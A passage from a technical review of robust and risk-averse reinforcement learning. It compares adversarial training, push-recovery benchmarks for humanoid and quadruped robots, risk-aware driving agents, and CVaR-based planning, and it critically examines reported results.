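The new methods did better when the parameters drifted during the test. Zouitine and colleagues trained a drifting adversary against each frozen policy for five million steps, again with *L* = 0.001. TC-M2TD3 then scored 2,511 on Hopper, compared with 1,120 for M2TD3 and 1,642 for domain randomisation, and it also beat M2TD3 on the other four robots. This test favours the TC policies, which had trained against the same kind of adversary, but they also did well under other patterns. When the parameters moved steadily towards an extreme over the episode, TC-M2TD3 scored 2,228 on Hopper. M2TD3 scored 970, which was lower than the 1,722 for TD3, which had no robust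 training.

Domain randomisation also beat M2TD3 on all five robots against the drifting adversary. An engineer who expects slow changes might therefore try domain randomisation before training an adversary. Both approaches require a simulator with adjustable parameters, and a range of parameter values that includes the conditions the robot will meet.

In 2026, *TCRL* applied a similar limit on change between steps to observation attacks.

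### Adjusting the adversary's strength during training

Another remedy is to keep the adversary from becoming too strong for the agent. Lanier and colleagues point out that methods like RARL assume someone has already chosen a suitable set of disturbances. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, instead adjust the strength automatically. Their adversary interferes with the motor commands, and the robot carries out the mixture

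(1 − ε) × agent's action + ε × adversary's action

The strength ε starts at 0.1. The algorithm compares the distance between the two actions with a running average of earlier distances. By the published formula, ε rises when the actions are closer together than usual and falls when they are farther apart. This comparison is at best an indirect measure of the agent's progress, since it doesn't use the return.

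On Hopper, the best version scored 3,043 without an attack and 2,621 with falsified sensor readings, a loss of 14 percent. A setting β controls how slowly the running average changes. At β = 1, the average stays at its initial value of 0, so the formula can only reduce ε and the adversary should soon disappear. Yet this version scored almost as much, 2,972 and 2,566, so the Hopper result doesn't show that adjusting ε helped. Tests with 121 combinations of mass and friction per robot provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed both ordinary training and a fixed ε on all four robots, though the paper shows those results only as heatmaps.

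Other methods increase the difficulty on a schedule. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these, CAT and QARL, with plain RARL and its own method, RACER. CAT raises the adversary's strength step by step, while QARL starts with an adversary that chooses its attacks poorly and gradually makes it more rational. RACER penalises the adversary whenever the robot is in danger, for example when its torso is too low. This weakens the disturbance in critical states, as reward-preserving attacks do. RACER also penalises differences between the two networks' estimates of the robot's Q-values.

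Wu and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished policy and measured the return over five seeds:

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 | 153 | 268 | 498 |
| CAT | 229 | 144 | 193 | 301 |
| QARL | 254 | 145 | 293 | 498 |
| RACER | 300 | 190 | 310 | 499 |

CAT, which uses a fixed schedule, did worse than plain RARL on every task, and QARL did not clearly beat RARL on any. RACER had the highest average score on every task, but its 42-point lead over RARL on Walker-Run was smaller than either method's standard deviation of about 50. On Hopper-Stand, the standard deviation was as large as the score.

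The training data support the idea behind RACER more directly. Under ordinary adversarial training, the walking robot spent much of its time close to the ground and barely moving, where it could learn little about walking. With the risk penalty, it was mostly upright and moving. In a separate experiment, strengthening the attacks in dangerous states made the returns much worse. Weakening the attacks after a stumble makes sense for recovery, because it lets the robot practise returning to its normal gait.

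*Taming the Adversary* (2026) deals with oversized disturbances by weighing the harm they do against their size. The method's advantage was smaller on a pole-balancing task where failure doesn't end the run early.

### Planning for the worst action without a second learner

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, removed the trained adversary altogether. They consider disturbances δ that shift each motor command by at most ε, and train an extra critic, Q_adv, with the update

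Q_adv(*s*, *a*) ← reward + γ × expected value of [min over δ of Q_adv(*s′*, *a′* + δ)]

Here *a′* is the action that the policy chooses in the next state. The minimum gives the value under the worst shift at that step, and because the update repeats, the critic's estimates also reflect all later attacks. Nie and colleagues prove that the exact version of the update converges to the policy's value against its strongest possible adversary. In practice, gradient steps find δ approximately, so training needs no extra simulator runs for an adversary.

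The policy then maximises a weighted sum of its ordinary Q-value and Q_adv. The designer must choose the weight, which sets the balance between nominal and worst-case performance. If the two goals would change the network in conflicting directions, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each change. Nie and colleagues report that the policy resists several kinds of action attack better and maintains its nominal performance. Their method avoids overfitting to one trained opponent, but it relies on the critic being accurate for actions the robot has rarely tried.

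### Tasks with only one route

None of the robot tasks in these experiments offers a choice between a safe route and a risky one. The robots run, stand up or balance on plain ground, so they can respond to a disturbance only by moving differently. A walker might take shorter steps on a slippery floor, giving up some speed to avoid falling. This resembles keeping to the middle of the bridge, which Schott and colleagues count as local robustness. The high average returns of TC-M2TD3 show that it was less conservative than M2TD3, but not whether it would take a sensible detour.

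The returns also don't measure how quickly a robot recovers from a single push, because the trained adversaries act throughout the episode and the masses and friction stay changed.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, make the related criticism that benchmarks such as MuJoCo may not include explicit interaction between the agent and objects around it. They instead used the cooking game Overcooked and changed the kitchen once, before the episode began, by putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter or onions in a pot. These changes seldom interfered with what standard agents had learned to do, but they greatly reduced the agents' rewards, mainly because the kitchen looked unfamiliar.

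Adversarial training alone could fail here too, because an agent that earns no reward in the changed kitchen has nothing to learn from. Wang and Liu therefore first trained the agent to act much as it did in the normal kitchen, then continued with reinforcement learning. The resulting agents were more robust and sometimes also did better in the normal kitchen. But they were still scored on the reward for serving soup, and the task had no dangerous shortcut to avoid.

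A simple way to test route choice would be to give one of the simulated walkers a short icy path and a longer dry one to the same goal. The tester could vary how quickly the adversary is allowed to change the ice, and record which path the walker takes and how many times it falls.

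## Walking robots under pushes and sensor errors

Legged-robot researchers often test recovery with a single push. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, did this in simulation with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. Each push instantly changes the speed of the robot's body forwards, backwards, left or right. The push's strength is its impulse, *J* = *m*Δ*v*, the robot's mass times the change in speed, in newton-seconds (N·s). For this 33 kg robot, a change of 3 m/s is an impulse of 99 N·s.

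They used three main measures:

- **Success rate** is the share of trials in which the robot doesn't fall after the push. A trial counts as a fall if the torso hits something, the base of the body drops below 30 cm, or the robot leans more than about 53 degrees.
- **Recovery time** is how long the robot takes to bring its errors in speed and posture back below fixed limits. Each fall counts as a fixed penalty time.
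- **J80** is the largest impulse at which the robot stays up in more than 80 percent of trials, averaged over the four directions.

The table compares their method, Adversarial Dynamics Priors (ADP), with three others. Success rate and recovery time are for pushes of 99 N·s.

| Training | Success rate | J80 (N·s) | Recovery time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 49.5 | 10.52 |
| Dynamics reward | 14.1% | 66.0 | 9.73 |
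| AMP | 73.4% | 99.0 | 4.76 |
| ADP | 91.4% | 115.5 | 2.48 |

Compared with AMP, the strongest of the other methods, ADP raised J80 by 16.7 percent and cut recovery time by 47.9 percent. The J80 gain is imprecise because Lee and colleagues increased the push in steps of 16.5 N·s, and the gain is one step. AMP's reported J80 of 99 N·s also conflicts with its success rate at that push. It stayed up in only 73.4 percent of trials, so its J80 should be lower by the paper's definition, unless the two figures come from different runs.

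ADP's shorter average recovery time comes partly from fewer falls. The penalty for a fall must be about 11 seconds, since the policy trained on the task reward alone nearly always fell and averaged 10.52 seconds. Assuming an 11-second penalty, trials without a fall averaged about 1.7 seconds for ADP and 2.5 for AMP. ADP's recovery time is therefore about a third shorter than AMP's when the robot stays up, compared with about half when falls are included.

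A quantity called the capture point gives an idea of how hard these pushes are. It is the place where a robot would have to put its foot to come to a stop, according to a simple model that treats the robot as an inverted pendulum:

capture point = *x* + *v* / √(*g*/*h*)

Here *x* is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, *v* its velocity, *h* its height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. If *h* is 0.7 metres, a push that adds 3 m/s to *v* moves the capture point by 0.8 metres, more than half the robot's height, so the robot will probably need several steps to recover. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) used the capture point and similar measures to train another humanoid, which recovered from 93.4 percent of varied starting poses and falls. It never learned to stand up when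 trained without these measures.

### A discriminator instead of an attacker

The word "adversarial" in ADP refers to a discriminator, a network that helps set the reward, and nobody attacks the robot. Training works as follows:

1. An optimiser computes example movements for a simplified model of the robot.
2. The discriminator learns to tell short stretches of these examples from stretches of the robot's own movement.
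3. The robot earns extra reward when the discriminator rates its movement as close to the examples.

Each stretch records the speed of the centre of mass, the body's angular momentum, the forces on the feet and which feet touch the ground. Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP) also uses a discriminator, but the discriminator's inputs are joint positions and speeds. The "dynamics reward" method measures the distance to the examples directly, without a discriminator.

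A push changes momentum and foot forces before it changes the joints much, which may explain ADP's advantage. When Lee and colleagues removed information about which feet touch the ground, the success rate fell to 30.5 percent. The success rate also depended heavily on the length of the stretches. It was 91.4 percent with eight time steps, 49.2 percent with four, and 33.6 percent with sixteen.

Lee and colleagues also pushed a real G1 by hand and filmed it recovering. They describe these trials as qualitative and report no success rates, so the gains were measured only in simulation.

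### Falling and getting up again

ADP's success rate counts every fall as a failure, but a robot that gets up quickly may still do its job. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ReLoco* with Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5 kg humanoid. In simulation, they knocked it down with forces of 1,600 to 2,000 N lasting 0.3 seconds. They counted a recovery only if the robot stood up within five seconds and later followed its commanded speed again, with an average error of at most 0.3 m/s. This criterion closely matches the definition of local robustness, because the robot has to resume its task.

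The ReLoco policy recovered from 97.0 percent of these falls, compared with 8.2 percent for a policy trained on the task reward alone. When nothing disturbed it, ReLoco followed speed commands less accurately, with an error of 0.127 m/s compared with 0.072 m/s for the other policy. The size of this error depends on the training method. A version that mixed its examples of walking and getting up recovered from 92.3 percent of falls but had an error of 0.86 m/s. Each figure comes from a single trained policy.

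Fu and colleagues kicked the real Tiangong robot 47 times while it stood. It stayed up five times, fell and got up 34 times, and shut down to protect its hardware eight times. They excluded the shutdowns when reporting that the robot recovered from every fall. If the shutdowns count as failures, the robot stayed up or got back up after 39 of 47 kicks, or 83 percent. When they kicked it while it was walking or running, it resumed its task in 20 of 21 trials.

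*RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026) tested whether nearby walls help a robot recover from pushes. On an open floor, a simulated G1 recovered from 85 percent of 150 N pushes, while half a metre from a wall it recovered from all of them. The wall may not be the reason, because the robot also recovered from every push directed away from the wall. Each push lasted 0.1 seconds, so a 150 N push delivered an impulse of only 15 N·s. At 20 N·s, the success rate on the open floor was below 80 percent, whereas ADP's J80 on the same type of robot was 115.5. Such thresholds are hard to compare between studies because the pushes differ in duration and in where they hit the robot.

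### An attacker that looks for falls

A fixed set of pushes can miss the disturbance that a robot handles worst. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2024) trained an attacker to search for such weaknesses in controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg. The attacker observes the robot's state and chooses a new disturbance at every control step.

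Shi and colleagues tried rewarding the attacker with the negative of the robot's reward, as in RARL, but this attacker failed to make the robot fall. A walking robot is penalized at each step for faults such as missing the commanded speed or working its motors too hard, and these penalties stop once it falls. If a robot loses one point per step for walking badly, it loses 500 points by stumbling for 500 steps but only 50 by falling after 50 steps. An attacker trained to minimize the robot's return will therefore keep it upright.

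Shi and colleagues instead took a point from the attacker for every step the robot stayed up. They added small rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors, which gave the attacker something to learn from before it caused its first fall. The attacker still succeeded without the tilting and shaking rewards, or without the motor reward, but needed almost three times as much training. The attacker that aimed for a low return failed, which shows that such attackers can miss falls and may make a robot look safer than it is.

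### Why random pushes miss these falls

The first target was a simple controller without cameras, walking on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 N along each of two axes, about a fifth of the robot's weight, and made it fall every time. Shi and colleagues also tried four standard tests with the same maximum force: a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials.

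The attacker can wait until the robot's weight is on the wrong leg, then push again before the robot regains its balance. Random pushes are rarely timed this well. If making the robot fall required choosing the right one of two directions 20 times in a row, a random sequence would succeed about once in a million attempts.

The comparison somewhat favours the attacker, because the pushes in the standard tests changed much more slowly than the attacker's. But Shi and colleagues also trained a robot with random forces that changed five times a second, and a learned attacker still made it fall, although the attacker needed stronger forces than it did against a robot without this training.

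People also had trouble finding the weakness. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, who each had five minutes with a joystick, only three made the simulated robot fall. The quickest of the three averaged 4.0 seconds per fall, while a learned attacker that could change its commands only five times a second needed 1.38 seconds.

### Small errors that topple a strong controller

The second target was a controller that had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. Shi and colleagues limited the attacker to disturbances that the robot might really meet:

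| What the attacker changes | Range |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| The robot's estimate of its own orientation | ±3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N |

Each attack value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so an attack took at least 0.2 seconds to reach full strength. Shi and colleagues also penalised attackers whose output changed sharply with the robot's state. Without that penalty, the attacker jumped between extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do. An error of 3 degrees is realistic, since the robot's estimate was off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor.

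Within these limits, no single type of disturbance could make the robot fall, but any two types together could. For example, false commands combined with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees toppled both the simulated and the real robot, but both stayed up when the errors were limited to 2 degrees. For this controller, the paper reports only whether an attack succeeded, not a failure rate.

The size of the smallest successful attack can serve as a measure of robustness. J80 is similar, but it averages over pushes the tester has chosen, while the attack-based measure depends on the most harmful sequence an attacker can find, so a robot can do well on one and badly on the other.

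### Attack, repair and renewed attack

To fix the controller, Shi and colleagues trained it further, giving each robot a 5 percent chance of facing the learned attacker instead of random disturbances. They then trained new attackers against the retrained controller, and these failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator pushed it.

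Making the policy more robust barely affected how well it followed the commanded speed. The average error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of the four terrains, and it fell slightly on rough ground.

One repair may leave other weaknesses, as a second experiment with the simple controller showed. Shi and colleagues first trained it with random pushes mainly from the front and back, so it was weak against pushes from the side. The experiment then ran in four steps:

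1. An attacker found that pushes from the left made the robot fall.
2. Training against this attacker made the robot stronger on that side, but it remained weak on the other.
3. A new attacker found the remaining weakness and pushed from the right.
4. Training against the new attacker improved the robot's resistance on both sides.

Vinitsky and colleagues had addressed a similar problem by using several adversaries at once. Shi and colleagues instead trained adversaries one after another and could stop when a new one failed. But an adversary's failure doesn't prove that the robot is safe, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not find every weakness.

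### How much attack is too much

Shi and colleagues warn that attacking a high proportion of robots during training "can lead to over-conservative behaviors". This is plausible, but they report results only for attacking 5 percent of robots, so we can't tell whether 10 or 50 percent would be too much.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. They trained G1 policies against two types of attacker. One disturbed the robot at every step. The other was penalized for each step on which it attacked, and learned to save its attacks for vulnerable moments, such as the start of a staircase.

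They then tested the policies without disturbances. Policies trained against stronger attacks performed worse, and the decline was steeper for those trained under constant attack. Those policies ended up worse than a policy trained with random disturbances. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot under constant attack can detect the attack and learns to move defensively all the time. The paper shows these drops in performance only in a graph.

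Too few attacks were also a problem. As Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty per attack from 0.001 to 0.1, the attacker struck less often and the robot performed better. When they raised it to 10, attacks became so rare that the robot's performance fell again. This experiment supports the warning by Shi and colleagues only indirectly, because it varied the share of time under attack, while their warning concerns the share of robots.

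Training with selective attacks also helped on real terrain. In 20 trials on each surface, the resulting policy succeeded 90 percent of the time on slopes and 85 percent on stairs, compared with 55 and 45 percent for a policy trained with random disturbances.

Training on the wrong examples can cause a similar problem without an attacker. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, point out that a robot trained only on complete falls may treat every small stumble as one and drop to the ground when a step would have been enough. They therefore added example movements in which the robot catches itself early.

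Engineers can also give a robot more practice in dangerous situations without creating new disturbances. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict which terrain conditions were likely to make ANYmal tip over or hit its legs. They then used those conditions more often in training, while still choosing 30 percent of the terrain conditions evenly. On difficult simulated terrain, the failure rate was 4.8 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for the best alternative, but this difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. On the real robot, lower-leg collisions fell by 63 percent, with an improvement in all three pairs of training runs.

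### Robots that refuse a risky step

Most of these policies follow speed commands, so an operator or a navigation program chooses the route. In one simulation by Shi and colleagues, the attacker exploited this by steering the robot to the edge of a staircase before toppling it. A policy that follows speed commands can affect the route only by slowing down or stopping.

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for the ANYmal robot that can walk cautiously or boldly. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic estimates how likely different returns are, including rare disastrous ones, instead of only their average. They gave more weight to bad outcomes to make the robot cautious and more weight to good outcomes to make it bold. The policy receives the level of caution as an input,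 so an operator can change the level while the robot is walking.

On a simulated obstacle course, the robot got down steep stairs safely every time with the cautious setting but usually fell with the bold one. With the cautious setting, it did not try to climb a barrier 55 cm high or step into a pit 85 cm deep. With the bold setting, it tried both, usually getting over the barrier but often crashing in the pit.

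Schneider and colleagues then told a real ANYmal to walk up two steps at 1.2 m/s. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of attempts:

| Setting | 27 cm step: refused / failed / succeeded | 41 cm step: refused / failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Bold | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

No setting got the robot up the higher step, so refusing to climb it was the right choice. On the lower step, the robot succeeded less often with the cautious setting than with the bold one and failed slightly more often, so caution brought no visible benefit. With only eight attempts per setting, these differences may be due to chance.

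Refusing a dangerous obstacle is only part of global robustness. The cautious robot often stood in front of the step and ignored the command, like the agent that stops at the bridge. The obstacle course had a way around the barrier, but the operator had to choose it. Schneider and colleagues suggest connecting the policy to a navigation system that could use the risk setting when planning a route, but they left this to future work.

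### The price of caution on ramps and grass

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, measured how much caution reduced performance on a real Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot. They trained policies to maximise average return while keeping the average of their worst outcomes, a measure called CVaR, above a limit. That average covered the worst 5 percent of outcomes for the very cautious policy and the worst 25 percent for the moderate one. An ordinary policy had no such limit.

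| Policy | Flat: reward per second | Ramp: success | Ramp: reward per second | Grass: success | Grass: reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 1.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| Moderate | 1.31 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
| Ordinary | 1.35 | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

All three policies succeeded in every trial on flat ground, but the very cautious one earned 22 percent less reward per second there than the ordinary one. On the grass, which had soft cones hidden under the turf, the very cautious policy fell least often. On the ramp, it took short steps and failed to climb in 30 percent of trials, so the moderate policy did better there. The success rates are approximate, since Zeng and Dixit report figures such as 55 and 85 percent from 15 trials per setting, and neither corresponds to a whole number of trials.

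Since no level of caution was best everywhere, some researchers let the robot adjust it. The controller in *SafeMind* (2026) becomes more cautious within a few control cycles when a four-legged robot steps onto slippery ground or rubble. It reduces its caution more slowly as the robot's footing improves.

Zeng and Dixit used a bandit algorithm, which tries the three policies and gradually favours the one that earns the most reward. It settled on the ordinary policy on flat ground and the moderate one on the ramp, each within about two minutes. On the grass, it rejected the very cautious policy, which had the highest success rate, because the other two earned more reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the algorithm doesn't account for the risk of an accident, so it doesn't favour safer policies that earn less reward.

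## A racing car trained to avoid crashes

An agent trained with RARL still maximises its average return, so it may accept a small chance of an accident if its reward is high enough the rest of the time. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a risk term. In this method, RARARL, the agent driving a simulated racing car avoids actions whose value is uncertain, while the adversary seeks them out.

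The car drives around one oval track, the Michigan Speedway, in the racing simulator TORCS. The policy takes the last four camera images as input and chooses among nine combinations of steering with accelerating, coasting or braking. Its neural network ends in ten branches, called heads, each of which separately estimates the value of every action. The heads learn from different random samples of the policy's experience, so their estimates tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones.

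During training, the driver prefers actions with a high value of

Q(*s*, *a*) − λ × variance of Q₁(*s*, *a*), …, Q₁₀(*s*, *a*)

The adversary has ten heads of its own, which estimate the negative of the driver's reward. It uses the same formula with a plus sign:

Q_adv(*s*, *a*) + λ × variance of its ten estimates

Pan and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for both. Suppose nine of the driver's heads value a fast line through a bend at 10 and the tenth values it at 0. The mean is 9 and the variance is also 9, so the fast line scores 8.1. The driver would instead choose a slower line that all ten heads value at 8.5.

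While the car is moving and undamaged, the reward at each step is

0.025 × *v* × (cos θ − |sin θ| − 2*p*/*w*)

Here *v* is the speed, θ is the angle between the car's direction and the road, *p* is the distance from the middle of the road and *w* is the road's width. If the car is damaged or stuck, it receives a reward of −2.5 instead. Because the penalty is the same for both, the driver can't avoid risk by parking.

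The driver trains alone for the first 550,000 steps. After that, the adversary takes full control of the car for one action after every ten driver actions. This resembles a push, because the driver has to continue from wherever the adversary leaves the car. When Pan and colleagues added the adversary at the start instead, the driver earned no reward.

### Crashes with and without the risk term

Pan and colleagues tested each driver with no disturbances, with one random action after every ten of its own, and with actions from a trained adversary at the same rate. The table gives the crash penalties per episode, where 0 means no crashes and −2.5 corresponds to one penalty.

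| Training | Undisturbed | Random disturbance | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten heads alone | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random disturbance | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random disturbance and risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary and risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Against the adversary, combining the risk term with adversarial training improved the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. Compared with training under random disturbance, the risk term alone improved the score by 0.1, adversarial training alone by 1.1, and both together by 2.0. This may be because the heads' predictions can only differ about a danger that at least one head has learned to predict. Forcing this car into the wall takes many actions in the same direction, which random disturbances rarely produce, so without an adversary in training, all ten heads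 may fail to predict the danger.

Under random disturbance, training with either the adversary or the risk term alone removed at least half of the penalties, so the evidence for needing both is weaker there. A car trained with the adversary alone crashed more often on an undisturbed track than one trained with random disturbance. Adding the risk term eliminated these extra crashes.

The table can't show which risk term helped, because the last row combines both: the driver avoids disagreement and the adversary seeks it out. Pan and colleagues did not test a cautious driver with an ordinary adversary, or an ordinary driver with a risk-seeking one.

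The finished driver doesn't use the risk term either. In the tests it chooses the action with the highest mean value, and the rule that updates its Q-values doesn't contain the variance. The risk term therefore affects only which situations the two players visit during training. Any caution in the finished driver must come from the crash penalty and from its training in those situations.

Other features of the experiment make the results less certain. The scores are "average best" values, which suggests that Pan and colleagues picked the best result from each training run, and the table has no error ranges. They describe the opponent in the tests only as a trained adversarial agent. If the driver had trained against that same agent, the score of −0.1 may be too favourable because of the overfitting that Vinitsky and colleagues found. The paper shows progress along the track only in graphs,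 so it is hard to judge how much caution slowed the driver down.

The crash penalties also combine the two abilities, because a driver can avoid the wall either by keeping farther away from it or by steering back more quickly after the adversary's turn. A tester could separate these by recording the car's distance from the wall before each disturbance and the time it takes to return to its course. Even then, the track would offer little choice of route, because the reward formula favours the middle of the road and gives nothing to a car that drives straight ahead along the very edge.

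### Disagreement and chance

A penalty based on the variance between heads disappears once a danger is well known, even if the danger remains. Suppose 15 percent of crossings of a bridge end in a fall. Each head estimates an average, so after enough crossings all ten heads converge to the same number. Their variance drops to zero, which removes the penalty, although the risk of a fall is still 15 percent.

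Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, measured the two kinds of uncertainty separately. They used disagreement among networks to measure the agent's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, and the spread of outcomes to measure chance, which remains however much the agent learns. They estimated the spread with distributional reinforcement learning, as Schneider and colleagues did for ANYmal.

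In one study, agents drove a 12-metre truck across a simulated intersection where obstacles hid the crossing traffic. In light traffic, an agent trained to maximise the average return drove through at full speed if it saw no other vehicle, and collided in 10.8 percent of runs. An agent trained to maximise the mean of the worse half of outcomes slowed down until it could see whether traffic was coming, and collided in 0.1 percent. It took an average of 24.0 seconds to cross, compared with 15.8 for the first agent. Both agents' estimates included the small chance of a collision, so they behaved differently because the second agent gave it more weight. The collision rates are higher than real ones would be, because the simulated cars never brake for the truck.

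Disagreement among the truck's networks also helped when other cars drove faster than in training. The crossing cars drove at up to 15 m/s in training, and collisions increased sharply when Hoel and colleagues raised this to as much as 25 m/s in a test. Making the truck stop before the intersection whenever its networks disagreed too much cut collisions almost to zero, but more runs ended with the truck still waiting. The truck was then safe but over-conservative, like the agent that stays in front of the bridge.

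In dense traffic, a truck that stopped only when the spread of outcomes was too large took 71.1 seconds on average to cross and had no collisions. With a looser limit on the spread and an added limit on disagreement, it took 48.9 seconds, also with no collisions. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also measures spread and disagreement separately.

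### The mean of the worst outcomes

Hoel and colleagues used conditional value at risk (CVaR) for their cautious truck, as Zeng and Dixit did for their walking robot. CVaR is the mean of the worst fraction *q* of outcomes. At *q* = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as *q* approaches zero it approaches the worst possible outcome.

The earlier gust example shows how CVaR can change the choice of route. With a 50 percent chance of recovery, 85 percent of bridge crossings earn 10 points and 15 percent earn 0, so the mean is 8.5. The worst 20 percent of crossings include all the falls and a few successes, and their mean is

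(15 × 0 + 5 × 10) / 20 = 2.5

The detour always earns 8, so it is worse than the bridge on average but much better by this measure. The agent switches to the detour at any *q* below 0.75.

CVaR also limits how many falls the agent accepts as its balance improves. If a share *p* of crossings end in a fall, and *p* is smaller than *q*, the bridge is worth 10 × (1 − *p*/*q*), which exceeds 8 only if *p* is below 0.2 × *q*. At *q* = 0.2, the agent crosses only if fewer than 4 percent of its crossings would end in a fall, which requires a chance of recovery of about 87 percent. An engineer can then improve the agent's balance without causing the large rise in falls described earlier. An explicit limit on accidents can also prevent that rise.

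A penalty on variance can work in this example too, but it also penalizes unusually good results. Suppose a third route earns 8 points in half of all runs and 30 in the rest. It never does worse than the detour, but its mean is 19 and its variance is 121, so with λ = 0.1 it scores only 6.9 and the agent takes the detour. CVaR never ranks this route below the detour. The same problem can arise in RARARL when some heads give an action a much higher value than the others do.

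### One budget for the whole run

A risk-averse agent that assumes its model is correct can choose the same policy as a robust agent that allows for errors in its model. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that maximising CVaR is equivalent to planning against an adversary with a limited budget for the whole run.

Their adversary changes the transition probabilities. At step *t*, it multiplies the probability of the transition that occurs by a factor δₜ, and it must keep the total probability equal to 1. Along every possible run, the product of the factors may not exceed a budget *K*:

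δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ *K*

The policy's expected return under the worst such adversary is its CVaR at *q* = 1/*K*. At *q* = 0.2, the budget *K* is 5, so the adversary can make falls on the bridge five times as likely, raising their probability from 15 to 75 percent. The remaining 25 percent of crossings earn 10 points, so the expected return is 2.5, the same as the mean of the worst 20 percent of crossings without the adversary.

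The proof works because only the product of the factors matters, and this product multiplies the probability of each complete run by a number between 0 and *K*. The adversary does the most harm by multiplying the probabilities of the worst runs by *K* until they add up to 1, and the probabilities of all other runs by 0. The remaining runs are the worst 1/*K* of the original ones, and their mean return is the CVaR.

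This adversary is weaker than one that can use its full budget at every step. Suppose the agent falls only if it slips twice in a row, and each slip has a 10 percent chance. It then falls in 1 percent of crossings. An adversary with a budget of 5 for the whole run can raise this to 5 percent. One that can multiply the probability of a slip by 5 at each step can raise it to 25 percent, because each slip then has a 50 percent chance. A planner that faces the second adversary may therefore avoid a route on which the agent can recover from a single slip, while a planner that uses CVaR gives more credit for that recovery.

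The adversary also can't create a danger that has probability zero in the model, because it only rescales probabilities (Godbout and Durand, 2025, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*). In the gridworld of Schott and colleagues, every nominal move succeeds, so all runs of a fixed plan are identical. The worst 20 percent are then no worse than the average, and CVaR gives a planner no reason to avoid the black cells. CVaR therefore leads to safer routes only if the model includes some chance of an accident. The Wasserstein adversary in that experiment was not limited to events that are possible in the model.

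### Why the best choice can depend on earlier luck

CVaR is harder to plan with than an average because the best action may depend on what has already happened. Suppose the agent receives a 20-point bonus before the fork in half of all runs, and it maximises the mean of the worst half. Runs with the bonus earn at least 20 points and runs without it earn at most 10, so the worst half is exactly the runs without the bonus. Their mean is 8.5 on the bridge and 8 on the detour, so a plan made at the start takes the bridge if there is no bonus.

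If the agent instead applies the same rule only once it reaches the fork without the bonus, the bridge has a CVaR of 7 and the agent takes the detour. The adversary has a budget of 2 and has used all of it to remove the bonus, so it cannot make the bridge more dangerous.

Chow and colleagues handled this by adding the remaining risk level to the state, so that the agent knows how much of the budget is left. They then used a form of value iteration that they believed would find the best policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a small counterexample. The algorithm chooses the best action separately for each risk level, which amounts to letting the agent respond after the adversary has divided up its budget, but a real policy has to work however the adversary divides it. The computed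 value can therefore be too high, and the policy can be suboptimal however finely the algorithm discretizes the risk levels.

The equivalence between CVaR and the budgeted adversary is still valid, because it holds for every fixed policy. Godbout and Durand also proved that, in some problems, this method cannot produce a single policy that is best for every initial risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution an engineer needs.

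### Safer paths through a field of obstacles

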